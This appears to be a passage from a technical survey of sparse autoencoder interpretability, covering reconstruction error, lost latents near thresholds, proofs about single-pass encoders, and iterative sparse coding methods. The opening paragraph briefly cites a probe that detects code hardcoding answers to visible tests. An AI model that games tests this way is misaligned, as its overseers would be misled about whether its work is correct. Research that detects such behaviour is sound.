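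Some studies measure how much useful information the whole reconstruction error contains. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a linear probe, a simple classifier that separates correct code from code with hardcoded answers to visible tests. The SAE's reconstruction kept 26% of the probe's margin, the score by which it separates the two classes, and the error contained the other 74%. This probe had failed the study's check for whether an SAE can explain a probe, so it is probably an unusually bad case.

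*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports the opposite for an SAE designed to keep what the language model needs for prediction. The SAE's reconstruction error was almost perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction loss (absolute cosine similarity 0.01, below chance). Replacing the original activations with the reconstructions lowered the loss, which no other method in the comparison achieved. An SAE can therefore discard a part of the activation that prediction doesn't need, but training on squared error alone doesn't favor this.

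Weak results from classifiers that use SAE latents are harder to interpret. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) finds that such classifiers don't help in ordinary probing tasks. In an Alignment Forum comment on negative probing results, Sam Marks argues that even if an SAE lost no information, a classifier on its latents might not generalize better than one on the raw activations. Failing to beat the raw activations is therefore not evidence of lost information.

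Weak latents account for only part of the reconstruction error. Some features are missing from the dictionary, and *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) trains a second SAE on the error to capture those from specialist domains. The error may also contain structure that no sum of feature directions can represent. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites an argument that only some of a model's features are linear. The 74% in the code experiment is therefore an upper limit on what the cutoff removed, and the true share could be far smaller.

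Comparing SAEs with different L0s doesn't isolate the threshold's effect either, because training at a low L0 also changes the atoms, as *Sparse but Wrong* showed. A cleaner test would keep one trained SAE, lower its thresholds in steps, and measure the language model's loss and how well known concepts are detected. There is little direct evidence of this kind. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test, but the result above covers only squared error.

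### Below the threshold or wrongly computed

A latent can be zero because its pre-activation is correct but too low, or because the encoder computed the pre-activation wrongly. The three-atom example shows the difference. Use the encoder whose rows equal the atoms, with a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5:

| Input | True value of latent 2 | Pre-activation of latent 2 | Code with threshold 0.5 | Code with threshold 0.3 |
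|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4·d2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0.4, 0) |
| 1·d1 + 0.4·d2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

The feature is equally strong in both inputs. Lowering the threshold recovers it in the first input, but recovering it in the second requires a better way of computing the code.

Real SAEs lose many latents close to the cutoff. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Among latents active on the original text, those closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6% of the time. In one case with k = 128, a latent ranked 128th on the original sentence and 155th on the paraphrase, so it became inactive even though the meaning was the same.

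The losses were concentrated in rare latents, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors. When k rose from 32 to 128, the average chance that such a latent survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. A larger k admits more weak activations, and these are easily displaced. Part of the decline may come from how the test counts losses, because a latent that a smaller k never activates can't count as lost.

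Huang and colleagues then added a training term. If a latent is active on a text, the term keeps it ranked above its closest competitors on the text's paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the survival rate of rare latents from 46.7% to 55.5%, with almost no change in squared error. The term didn't help on Gemma 2 9B. Some of the latents may represent particular wording, in which case they should disappear when the wording changes. Another limitation is that the test averages activations over each text, although the SAEs learn to reconstruct individual tokens. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the lost latents correspond to concepts that people would recognize.

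In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked at the pre-activations directly. They compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel", using 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's latents, although one would expect them to stay active on that word.

In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in the text's earlier layers. On the noun, around 80% of these had pre-activations near zero, and few were strongly negative. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" means between −θ and θ, where θ is the latent's threshold. This range doesn't distinguish the two cases in the table above, because both 0.4 and −0.1 lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Bolik and colleagues think interference from the adjective is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The network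 may also represent the noun differently when the adjective precedes it.

Another possible cause is absorption, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) illustrates with a latent for "math" that stays inactive when a latent for "algebra" is active. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of two. It doesn't seem to be the main cause of the lost noun latents, since Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar trends.

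### Feature lists and circuits

Researchers often summarize an activation by listing its active latents. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), for example, ranks up to 150 latents by strength and leaves out those at zero. A feature that stays below its threshold on every prompt can't appear in such a list. Some researchers also apply a second cutoff. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) counts interpretable features using only activations above a chosen value, and notes that raising this value leaves fewer but clearer features.

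The threshold matters even more if researchers ignore the strength of the activations. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) records only whether each latent is present, on the grounds that the meaning of the magnitudes is poorly understood. In the detection example, 73% of the recorded appearances would be false at a threshold of 0.2, and 31% of the real ones would be missed at 0.3.

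When a latent is missing from the list of active latents, another latent on the list may still carry the information. Bricken and colleagues found that their main Arabic latent stayed inactive on the prefix "al-", but another Arabic latent was active in exactly those places.

A circuit diagram shows how latents influence one another and the model's output, and it has no node for an inactive latent. The inactive latent's effect becomes part of the unexplained error and can also distort the values of the remaining latents. In the three-atom example, the missing feature contributes 0.4·d2 = (−0.2, 0.346) to the activation. The code (0.8, 0, 0) leaves an error of (0, 0.346). The −0.2 lowers the value of latent 1, so the diagram understates that feature as well as omitting the missing one.

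Testing a circuit only on reconstructions can hide the effect of what the reconstructions leave out. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, removing 50 selected latents changed 32.7% of the code probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the original activations. The latents explained the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but its original decision depended mostly on the reconstruction error.

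Explanations can also be incomplete because researchers interpret only a few of the active latents. In *From Correlation to Cause*, the 15 latents selected for their response to names explained 30.7% of the activation's variance, while the whole SAE explained 99.7%. Interpreting only those 15 leaves out far more of the variance than the SAE's reconstruction error does.

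## Why a single-pass encoder cannot recover every sparse code

O'Neill and colleagues prove that more training can't correct every pre-activation an encoder computes wrongly. However good the dictionary is, an encoder that applies a linear map and then a nonlinearity returns the wrong code for some sparse inputs, including inputs whose correct code a slower method could find.

### What compressed sensing guarantees

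An activation vector with M numbers doesn't normally determine a code with N > M entries. Compressed sensing, a theory that Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others developed in the mid-2000s, shows that it can do so if the code is sparse enough. Suppose that at most K entries are non-zero, and that the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every vector f with at most 2K non-zero entries:

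(1 − δ)‖f‖² ≤ ‖Df‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖f‖²

This is the restricted isometry property. If δ is below 1, two different K-sparse codes can't produce the same activation, because their difference has at most 2K non-zero entries and D can't map it to zero. If δ is below about 0.41, the right code is the one with the smallest L1 norm among all codes that reproduce x exactly, and one can find it in reasonable time.

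Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once M reaches a constant times K·log(N/K). The GPT-2 SAE that O'Neill and colleagues trained had N = 16,896 latents, M = 768 dimensions and about K = 36 active latents per token. K·log(N/K) is then about 220 with the natural logarithm, well below 768. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that the actual threshold may differ from this expression by a constant factor. A trained dictionary also isn't random, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that recovery is possible.

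The three-atom dictionary lacks the restricted isometry property for K = 2, because the code (1, 1, 1) maps to zero. A code with two active features is therefore unique only if negative entries are ruled out. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three vectors to represent red, green and blue in a plane. Each mixture of at most two of these colors has its own point, but white and black share a point.

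### The theorem and its proof

O'Neill and colleagues prove that an SAE whose encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortization gap. The theorem applies to codes with up to K non-zero entries, where K is at least 2, and to dictionaries that have the restricted isometry property and fewer dimensions than atoms. The proof does not use the restricted isometry property, which only ensures that there is a correct code to recover.

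Their proof allows codes of either sign and asks the encoder to return the absolute values. The argument is easier to follow, and just as valid, for non-negative codes and an encoder without biases. Multiply the encoder matrix by the dictionary:

R = WD

The entry R_ij is the pre-activation of latent i when feature j is active alone at strength 1. For a code f, the pre-activations are Rf, and the ReLU has to turn them back into f. The proof has three steps:

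1. **One active feature.** When feature i is active alone at strength 1, latent i must read 1, so R_ii = 1. Every other latent must be zero after the ReLU, so its response can be negative but not positive.
2. **Two active features.** When features i and j are both active at strength 1, latent i's pre-activation is R_ii + R_ij = 1 + R_ij. It must still equal 1, so R_ij = 0. The same argument for latent j gives R_ji = 0.
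3. **All pairs.** Repeating the second step for every pair makes every off-diagonal entry zero. R is then the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But R is a product that passes through only M dimensions, so its rank is at most M. Since M is smaller than N, this is impossible.

The ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, so it can hide interference on a latent that should be off but not on one that should be on. The second step therefore rules out the negative responses that the first step allowed.

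In the three-atom example, the atoms sum to zero. Any row that gives 1 for d1 must therefore give responses to d2 and d3 that add up to −1. The encoder can choose only how to divide this between them:

| Row for latent 1 | Response to d2 | Response to d3 | Reading for 1·d1 + 0.4·d2 | Reading for 1·d1 + 0.4·d3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (1, 0.577) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 |
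| (1, −0.577) | −1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The correct value for feature 1 is 1 in both cases. The second row gives this value when feature 2 is also active, but gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when feature 3 is active at 0.4 instead. With a similar row for latent 2, (0, 1.155), the encoder would return exactly (1, 0.4, 0) for the running example, but it would miss feature 2 at strength 0.4 when feature 3 is active at strength 1.

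If features 1 and 3 never occurred together in the training data, the second row would add nothing to the training error. Training can thus lower the average error by moving interference onto rare combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAE encoders fit the combinations in their training data in this way and fail on new ones.

### Biases, thresholds and gates

O'Neill and colleagues say that the theorem extends to encoders with biases but don't write out the proof. They say future work should measure the gap in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. The extension below is not from their paper, but it needs only a small change to the second step.

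Suppose latents i and j are both active, with true strengths a and c. In all of these encoders, an active latent's value is a linear function of the input plus a constant, so latent i outputs

a·R_ii + c·R_ij + b_i

This must equal a for a whole range of strengths a and c. Changing c must not affect it, so R_ij = 0. Changing a must change it by the same amount, so R_ii = 1, and b_i must then be zero. R is therefore the identity again, which contradicts its rank as before.

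The argument never mentions how the encoder decided that the two latents were active, so it covers each of the variants:

- **ReLU with biases.** The bias moves the point at which a latent switches on, but above that point the output is linear in the input.
- **JumpReLU.** The same holds above the threshold. The contradiction remains even if one excuses the encoder from detecting any feature below its threshold.
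- **TopK.** One considers inputs with exactly k active features and changes one strength at a time. Every pair of features belongs to some such set, so every off-diagonal response must be zero. BatchTopK works in the same way once its threshold is fixed.
- **Gated.** Here R is the magnitude path's matrix times D. Giving the gate its own weights doesn't help, and nor would a gate that never made a mistake, because one linear map still has to read the magnitudes next to every possible companion.

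The one exception is when every feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. A gated encoder with separate weights for its gate and magnitude paths can then set the magnitude weights to zero and the magnitude bias to 1. This gives each active latent the right value, so the only remaining difficulty is getting the gate to activate the right latents.

The L1 penalty doesn't solve the problem either. In the three-atom example, the best code under the penalty is (1 − 2λ, 0.4 − 2λ, 0). Raising a feature's strength by 0.1 still raises the optimal value of its latent by 0.1 and leaves the other latent unchanged. An encoder that produced these shrunken values exactly would need the same impossible R.

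An encoder can overcome the limit only if a latent's activation can depend on which other latents are active. O'Neill and colleagues note that iterative methods and multilayer encoders can do this.

### How large the error has to be

The theorem is a worst-case statement about exact recovery. It shows that the encoder gets some codes wrong, but not how many, how often they occur or how large the errors are. An encoder that was off by 0.001 on one combination in a billion would be consistent with it. O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap separately, on synthetic data.

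The condition that K is at least 2 is also necessary, because interference is unavoidable only when features occur together. A TopK encoder with k = 1 and rows equal to the atoms recovers every single-feature input exactly, however many atoms there are, because no other unit atom matches the input as well as the correct one.

The rank of R does give a lower limit on the average interference. Suppose every latent reads its own feature correctly when that feature is alone, so that R has ones on its diagonal. A matrix of this kind with rank M has squared entries that add up to at least N²/M. The off-diagonal responses then have a root mean square of at least

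√((N − M) / (M(N − 1)))

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the same expression, the Welch–Rankin bound, as the lower limit on the largest overlap between atoms in a dictionary. For three atoms in two dimensions, the bound is 0.5, and the encoder whose rows equal the atoms achieves it.

For 16,896 latents in 768 dimensions, a latent's typical response to another feature is about 0.035. If 35 other features are active with strength 1, and their contributions are as likely to be positive as negative, the typical error in an active latent is about 0.035 × √35, or 0.2. Training can make the error on real text lower than this by keeping the responses small for features that often occur together. It can also make the error higher, for instance by learning encoder rows that respond strongly to the wrong features.

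### When a ReLU encoder finds the right latents

Several theorems show that ReLU encoders succeed by a weaker standard than the one in O'Neill and colleagues' result, so they don't contradict it. Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) prove in *Sparse coding and autoencoders* that a layer of ReLUs can find the support of a sparse code with high probability if the rows of its weight matrix are already close to the true atoms. Their theorem doesn't require the latents to have the right values.

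The proof assumes non-negative codes whose strengths lie between a and b, with mean m. Let μ be the largest overlap between two atoms, and let δ now stand for the largest distance between an encoder row and its atom. Each active feature of strength 1 then adds at most δ + μ to an inactive latent's input. With K active features, the expected interference is at most Km(δ + μ). The encoder subtracts twice this bound as a bias, so an inactive latent can switch on only if the total strength of the active features is more than twice its expected value. This happens with probability at most exp(−2Km²/(b − a)²).

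The bias must not switch off real features as well. For that, the proof requires the weakest active feature to satisfy

a ≥ K(b + 2m)(δ + μ) / (1 − δ)

This condition is demanding. Even if the rows are perfect and every active feature has strength 1, it reduces to 3Kμ ≤ 1. In a dictionary with 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so K can be at most 9. The GPT-2 SAE had about 36 active latents per token, so the theorem doesn't cover it. In Rangamani and colleagues' simulations, with up to 4,096 atoms in 100 dimensions, the codes had only about two non-zero entries. The simulations also used a much smaller bias than the theorem's, to recover more of the support.

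Rangamani and colleagues also prove that the expected gradient of the reconstruction loss is close to zero near the true dictionary. Training that reached that region would therefore be unlikely to leave it, but the proof doesn't show that training would reach it from a random start. O'Neill and colleagues place a 2019 analysis of autoencoder training by Nguyen, Wong and Hegde in the same group. That analysis also assumes that the codes come from a random distribution, so an encoder can succeed with high probability on most codes without being guaranteed to succeed on all of them.

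In the three-atom example, the encoder whose rows equal the atoms underestimates the strengths of two features that are active together, but it still finds both whenever the weaker is more than half as strong as the other. It fails to find both in the running example because their strengths are 1 and 0.4.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only features that are either absent or present at strength 1. They ask when a single ReLU layer recovers the support, the set of active features. If the atoms are spread out evenly enough, the layer succeeds with high probability on random combinations of up to about M/log N active features. It can recover every combination only when at most about √M features are active, even with a very regular dictionary.

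Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, finds a similar contrast for features of varying strength. He takes a random dictionary and one fixed set of K active features, with strengths of at most 1. In the absence of noise, every latent's reading is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − p if

M ≥ (2K/ε²) · ln(2N/p)

The number of dimensions M that a single-pass encoder needs grows in proportion to K, as it does in compressed sensing. It also grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε requires four times as many dimensions, and no finite number gives exact readings. L1 minimization, by contrast, recovers the code exactly once M is large enough.

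The formula is conservative because it relies on a bound that holds for any distribution of strengths. Vompa also models the interference as Gaussian. He tested this on random dictionaries with 40,000 trials per setting, and the predicted failure rate was close to the actual one when failures were rare.

The Gaussian model roughly predicts how a single pass would perform at the size of the GPT-2 SAE. If 16,896 atoms point in random directions in 768 dimensions and 36 features are active at strength 1, each latent's interference has a standard deviation of about 0.22. A threshold of 0.7 would miss about 3 of the 36 features and falsely activate about 10 other latents. Lowering it to 0.5 would miss almost none but falsely activate nearly 180. No threshold would normally recover the whole support, even though M is more than three times K·log(N/K).

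Language features aren't random, and those that often occur together may have similar directions. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap can make both easier to detect when they appear together. The same overlap could be misleading in an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July".

### How many dimensions linear recovery needs

O'Neill and colleagues require exact codes. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, allow a small error and ask how many dimensions a linear readout needs. The readout multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, with no ReLU or threshold. Each of the N outputs must be within ε of the true feature value for every K-sparse code with values between −1 and 1.

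A number of dimensions proportional to K²·log N is provably enough, and at least a constant times (K²/log K)·log(N/K) is provably necessary, with constants that depend on ε. Doubling K, the number of active features, therefore multiplies the required number of dimensions by nearly four, whereas in compressed sensing it slightly less than doubles it.

The upper bound comes from adding up worst-case interference. If every pair of atoms overlaps by less than ε/K, then K active features together change a reading by less than ε. Random directions overlap this little in about K²·log N/ε² dimensions.

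The lower bound is a quantitative version of the rank argument. With too few dimensions, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one feature's row responds to the other's atom by more than ε/K. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then shows that some row has at least 2K such responses. At least K of them have the same sign, so an input that activates those K features disturbs that row's reading by more than ε. The bound also applies to encoders whose rows differ from the atoms. Such rows can be useful if they are nearly perpendicular to the other features' atoms.

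Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the difference with a million features, 100 of them active at once. By their figures, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. A typical transformer with 4,096 dimensions would have ample room for the first and far too little for the second. The example cites Garg and colleagues for the linear bound but doesn't appear in their paper. The two numbers come from setting the unknown constants to 1:

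- nonlinear: 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920
- linear: (100² / ln 100) × ln(10,000) = 20,000

Another problem with the linear figure is that its lower bound holds only if ε exceeds √5·K^1.5/√N, which is 2.24 here. An error limit of 2.24 is meaningless because the features lie between −1 and 1, so a readout that always returned zero would already be within 1 of the truth. Garg and colleagues consider the condition unimportant because they have in mind K of about log N, which is 14 for a million features. With K = 14, the condition allows any ε above about 0.12, and the same formulas give about 160 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 830 for linear.

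With the constants included, the random construction behind the upper bound would need over 2 million dimensions for K = 100 and an error limit of ε = 0.5, which is more than the number of features. Vompa's formula for a single fixed set of features gives about 15,000 dimensions for the same K and ε, with a 1% chance of failure. The figures of 920 and 20,000 are therefore best read as showing how the requirements scale, and they don't establish that 4,096 dimensions are too few for a linear readout on typical inputs.

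An SAE encoder has a threshold that can completely remove interference on inactive features, whereas a linear readout has to be nearly right for those features too. If only feature 1 is active in the three-atom example, the pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The linear readout is off by 0.5 on two features, but a ReLU sets both to zero, which makes the code exactly right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a linear map with a nonlinearity as a separate case, where the required number of dimensions depends on the activation function and the inputs.

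In the worst case, however, thresholds don't remove the quadratic growth in the number of dimensions. Garg and colleagues consider features that are either 0 or 1, and require only that a feature's reading be above a fixed threshold when the feature is present and below that threshold when it is absent. They again find that the number of dimensions must grow as (K²/log K)·log(N/K). Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't help, because an increasing activation function can't reverse the order of two readings. If some input without the feature gives a higher reading than some input with it, no threshold can separate them.

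The result is stated for K below √N, which would include the case of 100 active features in a million. But the proof reuses a step that holds only when N is larger than about 4K³, or 4 million here, so it doesn't clearly cover this case. The result also assumes a fixed threshold for each latent. A TopK encoder's cutoff changes from input to input, so active latents only have to outrank the inactive ones on the same input. The proof doesn't rule out a lower requirement for TopK encoders.

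These limits may apply to the language model's own layers as well as to the SAE, which would support Bricken and colleagues' worry about stronger inference methods. Vompa disagrees, citing a proof that transformers can carry out iterative sparse recovery over several layers. He infers that language models could use features packed too densely for a single-pass encoder to recover. He calls the connection to real language models speculative, and the proof does not show that trained models compute this way.

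## Computing the code by optimization on a fixed dictionary

An iterative method can avoid the limits described in the previous section because it computes the reconstruction error left by its current code and uses it to correct the code. Inference-time optimization (ITO) applies such a method to an existing SAE. It keeps the decoder, discards the encoder and solves for a new code for each activation.

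Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published in 2024, gives two main reasons for trying this. Running the same algorithm on two dictionaries compares their atoms independently of the quality of their encoders, and ITO may reconstruct activations better than the encoder does. The update argues that Bricken and colleagues' worry about overly powerful methods applies less to ITO, because an ordinary SAE has already learned the dictionary. ITO could still activate a latent on an input where the language model cannot detect the feature.

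Finding the best code with at most k active latents is NP-hard, so practical algorithms approximate the solution. FISTA replaces the limit on L0 with an L1 penalty, which makes the problem convex. Matching pursuit and its variants keep the limit but choose the atoms greedily, one at a time.

### FISTA

FISTA minimizes ½‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁ for one activation x, with x measured from the decoder's bias. For non-negative codes it works as follows:

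1. Start with every latent at zero. Set the step size η to 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.
2. Move the current code a little further in the direction of its last change: q = f + β(f − previous f). The momentum β is zero at first and rises toward 1.
3. Compute the residual x − Dq and its inner product with every atom.
4. Add η times these inner products to q, subtract ηλ from every entry and set negative entries to zero. The result is the new f.
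5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the code stops changing.

Without the momentum in step 2, this is ISTA. Momentum improves the bound on how far the loss can be above its minimum after t iterations, from a constant divided by t to a constant divided by t².

In the three-atom example, x = 1·d1 + 0.4·d2 and the largest eigenvalue is 1.5, so η is 2/3. With λ = 0.1, FISTA produces these codes:

| Iteration | Code |
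|---|---|
| 1 | (0.47, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0.62, 0.02, 0) |
| 3 | (0.70, 0.10, 0) |
| 5 | (0.79, 0.19, 0) |
| Limit | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |

The first iteration is a single-pass encoder, and it misses the weak second feature. By the second iteration, part of d1's contribution has been removed from the residual, so the second feature's inner product with the residual is positive and latent 2 becomes active. The iterations converge to the code that minimizes the penalized loss, in which both latents are 2λ below their true values, as in the earlier shrinkage calculation. Refitting the two active latents by least squares, without the penalty, gives exactly (1, 0.4, 0).

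Large dictionaries need more iterations because they require a smaller step size η. The eigenvalues of DᵀD sum to the number of atoms N, and at most M of them are non-zero, where M is the dimension of the activation, so the largest is at least N/M. For the GPT-2 SAE with 16,896 latents and 768 dimensions, N/M is 22, so η can be at most about 0.045. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that 100 or more iterations are usually required. FISTA also needs a value for λ, and the same λ produces different L0s on different inputs, so matching the L0 of an existing SAE requires a search over λ.

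### Matching pursuit

Matching pursuit needs no λ, because the number of steps limits the number of active latents. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang introduced it in 1993. The non-negative version is:

1. Start with every latent at zero and set the residual equal to x.
2. Find the atom that has the largest inner product with the residual.
3. Add this inner product to the atom's latent, and subtract the same multiple of the atom from the residual.
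4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the code has the desired number of active latents or the residual is small enough.

On the three-atom example, four steps give:

| Step | Inner products with the residual | Atom chosen | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | d1 | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0, 0.3, −0.3 | d2 | (0.8, 0.3, 0) | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.15, 0, −0.15 | d1 | (0.95, 0.3, 0) | 0.0075 |
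| 4 | 0, 0.075, −0.075 | d2 | (0.95, 0.375, 0) | 0.0019 |

The inner products in step 1 are the pre-activations of the encoder whose rows are the atoms. Subtracting 0.8·d1 removes the interference that hid the second feature, so it is found in step 2. Its value is 0.3 instead of 0.4 because the first latent already accounts for part of that feature.

If negative values were allowed, d2 and d3 would tie in step 2, and the algorithm might choose the wrong feature, d3, with a value of −0.3.

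*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which also uses matching pursuit to train SAEs, restates three properties of the algorithm. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just chosen, and the squared error never rises. With enough steps, the reconstruction approaches the closest point to x that the dictionary can express. The paper points out that one can therefore choose the number of steps after training, and more steps will refine the same reconstruction.

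Steps 3 and 4 in the table select atoms that are already active, so an implementation has to add the new amount to the old value. Google DeepMind's published pseudocode overwrites the old value instead, which would leave latent 1 at 0.15 after the third step.

### Refitting the chosen atoms

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) corrects the earlier values after every choice:

1. Start with no chosen atoms and set the residual equal to x.
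2. Add the atom that has the largest inner product with the residual to the chosen set.
3. Fit all the chosen atoms to x together by least squares.
4. Recompute the residual from the fitted values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the set contains k atoms.

In the example, OMP chooses d1 and then d2, like matching pursuit. For these two atoms, the least-squares fit solves

f1 − 0.5·f2 = 0.8

−0.5·f1 + f2 = −0.1

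and the solution is exactly (1, 0.4). The right-hand sides are the encoder's pre-activations for the two latents. The encoder therefore computes the numbers needed for the correct values, but it reports them directly instead of solving the equations that account for the overlap.

The residual is now perpendicular to every chosen atom, so OMP never chooses the same atom twice. A least-squares fit can return negative values, so a non-negative code requires a constrained version of step 3.

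Google DeepMind found OMP inconvenient on GPUs and TPUs, the processors that run language models. Exact least-squares solvers work sequentially and access memory in patterns that suit these processors badly. Smith, who wrote that part of the update, used gradient pursuit instead, which replaces the exact fit with a single gradient step:

1. Start with every latent at zero and set the residual r equal to x.
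2. Compute the inner product of every atom with r, and add the atom with the largest one to the chosen set.
3. Let g contain the inner products of the chosen atoms, with zeros for all other atoms.
4. Compute the step size α = (r · Dg) / ‖Dg‖².
5. Replace f with f + αg, set any negative entries to zero and recompute r.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for the desired number of steps.

The inner products in step 2 identify the next atom. The inner products for the chosen atoms also give the direction in which changing the latents reduces the error fastest. The step size in step 4 is the α that minimizes ‖r − αDg‖², so it gives the largest possible reduction in that direction.

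In the example, two steps of gradient pursuit give (0.8, 0.3, 0), the same code as matching pursuit. After the first step, the residual is perpendicular to d1, so the second step changes only latent 2. Gradient pursuit can revise several latents together only from the third step onward. It approximates OMP, and a code with few active latents may need extra steps to reach the least-squares values.

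### Shrinkage and amortization are separate faults

In the example, each combination of penalty and inference method gives a different code. The encoders in this table have rows equal to the atoms. The ReLU encoder has a bias of −0.1, which would make it optimal for a single atom at λ = 0.1, and FISTA uses the same λ.

| | L1 penalty lowers the values | No penalty on the values |
|---|---|---|
| **One pass for all inputs** | ReLU encoder: (0.7, 0, 0), squared error 0.13 | JumpReLU or TopK encoder: (0.8, 0, 0), squared error 0.12 |
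| **Solved for each input** | FISTA: (0.8, 0.2, 0), squared error 0.04 | OMP: (1, 0.4, 0), squared error 0 |

Removing the penalty from the encoder raises the first latent's value but doesn't find the second feature. Optimizing the code separately for each input finds the second feature, but an L1 penalty keeps both latents' values too low.

Refitting the active latents corrects FISTA's code but not the encoder's, because only FISTA's support includes the second latent.

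In ITO experiments, if an SAE trained with an L1 penalty reconstructs better after researchers replace its encoder with OMP or gradient pursuit, the improvement may come from removing shrinkage, finding better supports, or both.

### Mistakes of greedy selection

OMP isn't always exact, and plain matching pursuit has further problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider an activation made of two atoms with strengths α1 and α2 and a positive inner product ρ. If matching pursuit chooses the first atom first, the latents receive

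α1 + ρα2 and α2(1 − ρ²)

Matching pursuit includes part of the second feature's strength in the first latent and sets the second latent too low. With strengths of 1 and 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the latents are 1.2 and 0.3. With ρ = −0.5, they are 0.8 and 0.3, as in the running example, so matching pursuit understates the first latent when the atoms point partly in opposite directions.

In this case, FISTA converges to the correct α1 and α2 only as λ approaches zero. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that it converges to them because it keeps adjusting both latents, but the penalty reduces each latent by λ/(1 + ρ). At λ = 0.1, the values are about 0.93 and 0.33. OMP, or FISTA followed by a refit, returns the true values.

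A more serious mistake is choosing an atom that doesn't belong in the code at all. Take two perpendicular atoms and a third atom that has an inner product of 0.6 with each of them. Let the activation contain the two perpendicular atoms at strength 1 and none of the third. Its inner products with the three atoms are 1, 1 and 1.2, so every greedy method here starts with the third atom. The methods then differ in how well they recover:

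- **Matching pursuit** gives the third atom a value of 1.2 and then adds each of the others at 0.28. No atom now has a positive inner product with the residual, so the non-negative version stops with a squared error of 0.40. It has no way to lower the value of an atom it has already chosen. Mallat and Zhang's convergence result doesn't apply, because it allows negative steps.
- **OMP** has a squared error of 0.44 with two atoms, although the correct pair would have none. After choosing all three, its refit gives the correct code and sets the third atom to zero. The mistake costs it one extra choice.
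- **Gradient pursuit** lowers the third atom from 1.2 to 0.84 at its third step and continues to correct it if it runs for longer.
- **FISTA** also activates the third atom early on but later reduces it. At λ = 0.1, the optimal code still gives it a value of 0.07, and the other two have 0.86 each. A refit then returns the correct code.

A TopK encoder with k = 2 and rows equal to the atoms would make the same wrong first choice and have no later steps to correct it.

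Barin-Pacela and colleagues also see an advantage in FISTA because its code is the solution to a stated problem and is unique under mild conditions, while a greedy code depends on the order in which the algorithm chose the atoms. FISTA's output is therefore easier to define, but the L1 problem it solves is itself a substitute for finding the true features.

### What the extra accuracy costs

O'Neill and colleagues count the floating-point operations for an SAE with N latents and M dimensions. One pass through the encoder and decoder takes about 4MN operations, or 52 million for the GPT-2 SAE. Each iteration of their ITO method takes almost as many, since it also multiplies by the dictionary twice. Running 100 iterations takes about 100 times as many operations as one pass through the SAE.

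Counting the large multiplications in the other algorithms in the same way gives the estimates below, with 36 active latents per token:

| Method | Main work per step | Steps | Total, in SAE passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 4MN | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pursuit | 2MN | 36 | 18 |
| OMP | 2MN, plus a small least-squares fit | 36 | about 19 |
| Gradient pursuit, as in DeepMind's pseudocode | 6MN | 36 | 54 |
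| FISTA | 4MN | 100 | 100 |

The pseudocode for gradient pursuit multiplies by the whole dictionary three times per step, although two of those multiplications need only the chosen atoms. An implementation that restricted those two to the chosen atoms would need little more arithmetic than matching pursuit. Smith kept the full multiplications because accelerators handle them well.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues suggest speeding up FISTA by precomputing I − ηDᵀD, which replaces the two matrix multiplications in each iteration with one. But this matrix has N × N entries, so using it saves arithmetic only if N is less than 2M. For the GPT-2 SAE, the matrix has 285 million entries, and multiplying by it takes 11 times as many operations as the two multiplications it replaces.

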